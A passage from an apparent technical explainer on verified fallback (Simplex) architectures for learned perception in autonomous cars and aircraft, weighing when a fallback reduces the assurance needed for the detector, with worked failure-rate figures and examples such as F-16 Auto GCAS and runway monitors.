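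Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues prove that the verified part can use unverified lane information and keep the original guarantee, as long as only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, using that information increases the risk. Suppose a lane error alone causes an unsafe action half the time, an unprotected missed obstacle does so half the time, and a lane error misleads the verified part half the time. When both detectors fail, the probability of an unsafe action is 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with neither.

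They argue that a vehicle needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. However, they count two functions as independent if neither feeds into the other. In their test, one learned model detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. Heavy spray could therefore cause both to fail together, a case the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Does a verified fallback make assurance of the detector unnecessary?

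The argument for a verified fallback holds for Sha's sorting programs because the verified routine can check everything that matters about the result. The argument is also attractive for vehicles. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the learned component without verifying the fallback again, but they also state that a fallback does not remove the need for some confidence in the main component.

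For the street vehicle, the developer earlier allowed one missed pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, on a street with one encounter an hour. If the fallback catches 99 of every 100 misses, the detector may miss roughly one pedestrian in 1,000. By the rule of three, testing the detector then takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss instead of 300,000. But the fallback has to achieve that rate in the encounters where the detector fails, which are likely to be difficult for the fallback too. If it caught only half of the misses, the detector could miss no more than about one pedestrian in 50,000.

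The fallback helps even less if it depends on the same perception. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues prove that their guarantee no longer holds if the verified part uses the output of a learned program that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault can then cause errors in both. Even a fallback with no learned parts can depend on a faulty sensor. If an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it switch off when a system it relies on fails, which leaves the pilot without automatic protection.

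The claim also fails for systems that cannot stop safely, such as a fixed-wing aircraft in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area as a fallback, but this works only until the fuel runs low. The three runway monitors together rejected 41% of all images, so an aircraft that broke off its approach at every alarm would hardly ever land. If it has no other way to find the runway, it will eventually have to rely on the detector.
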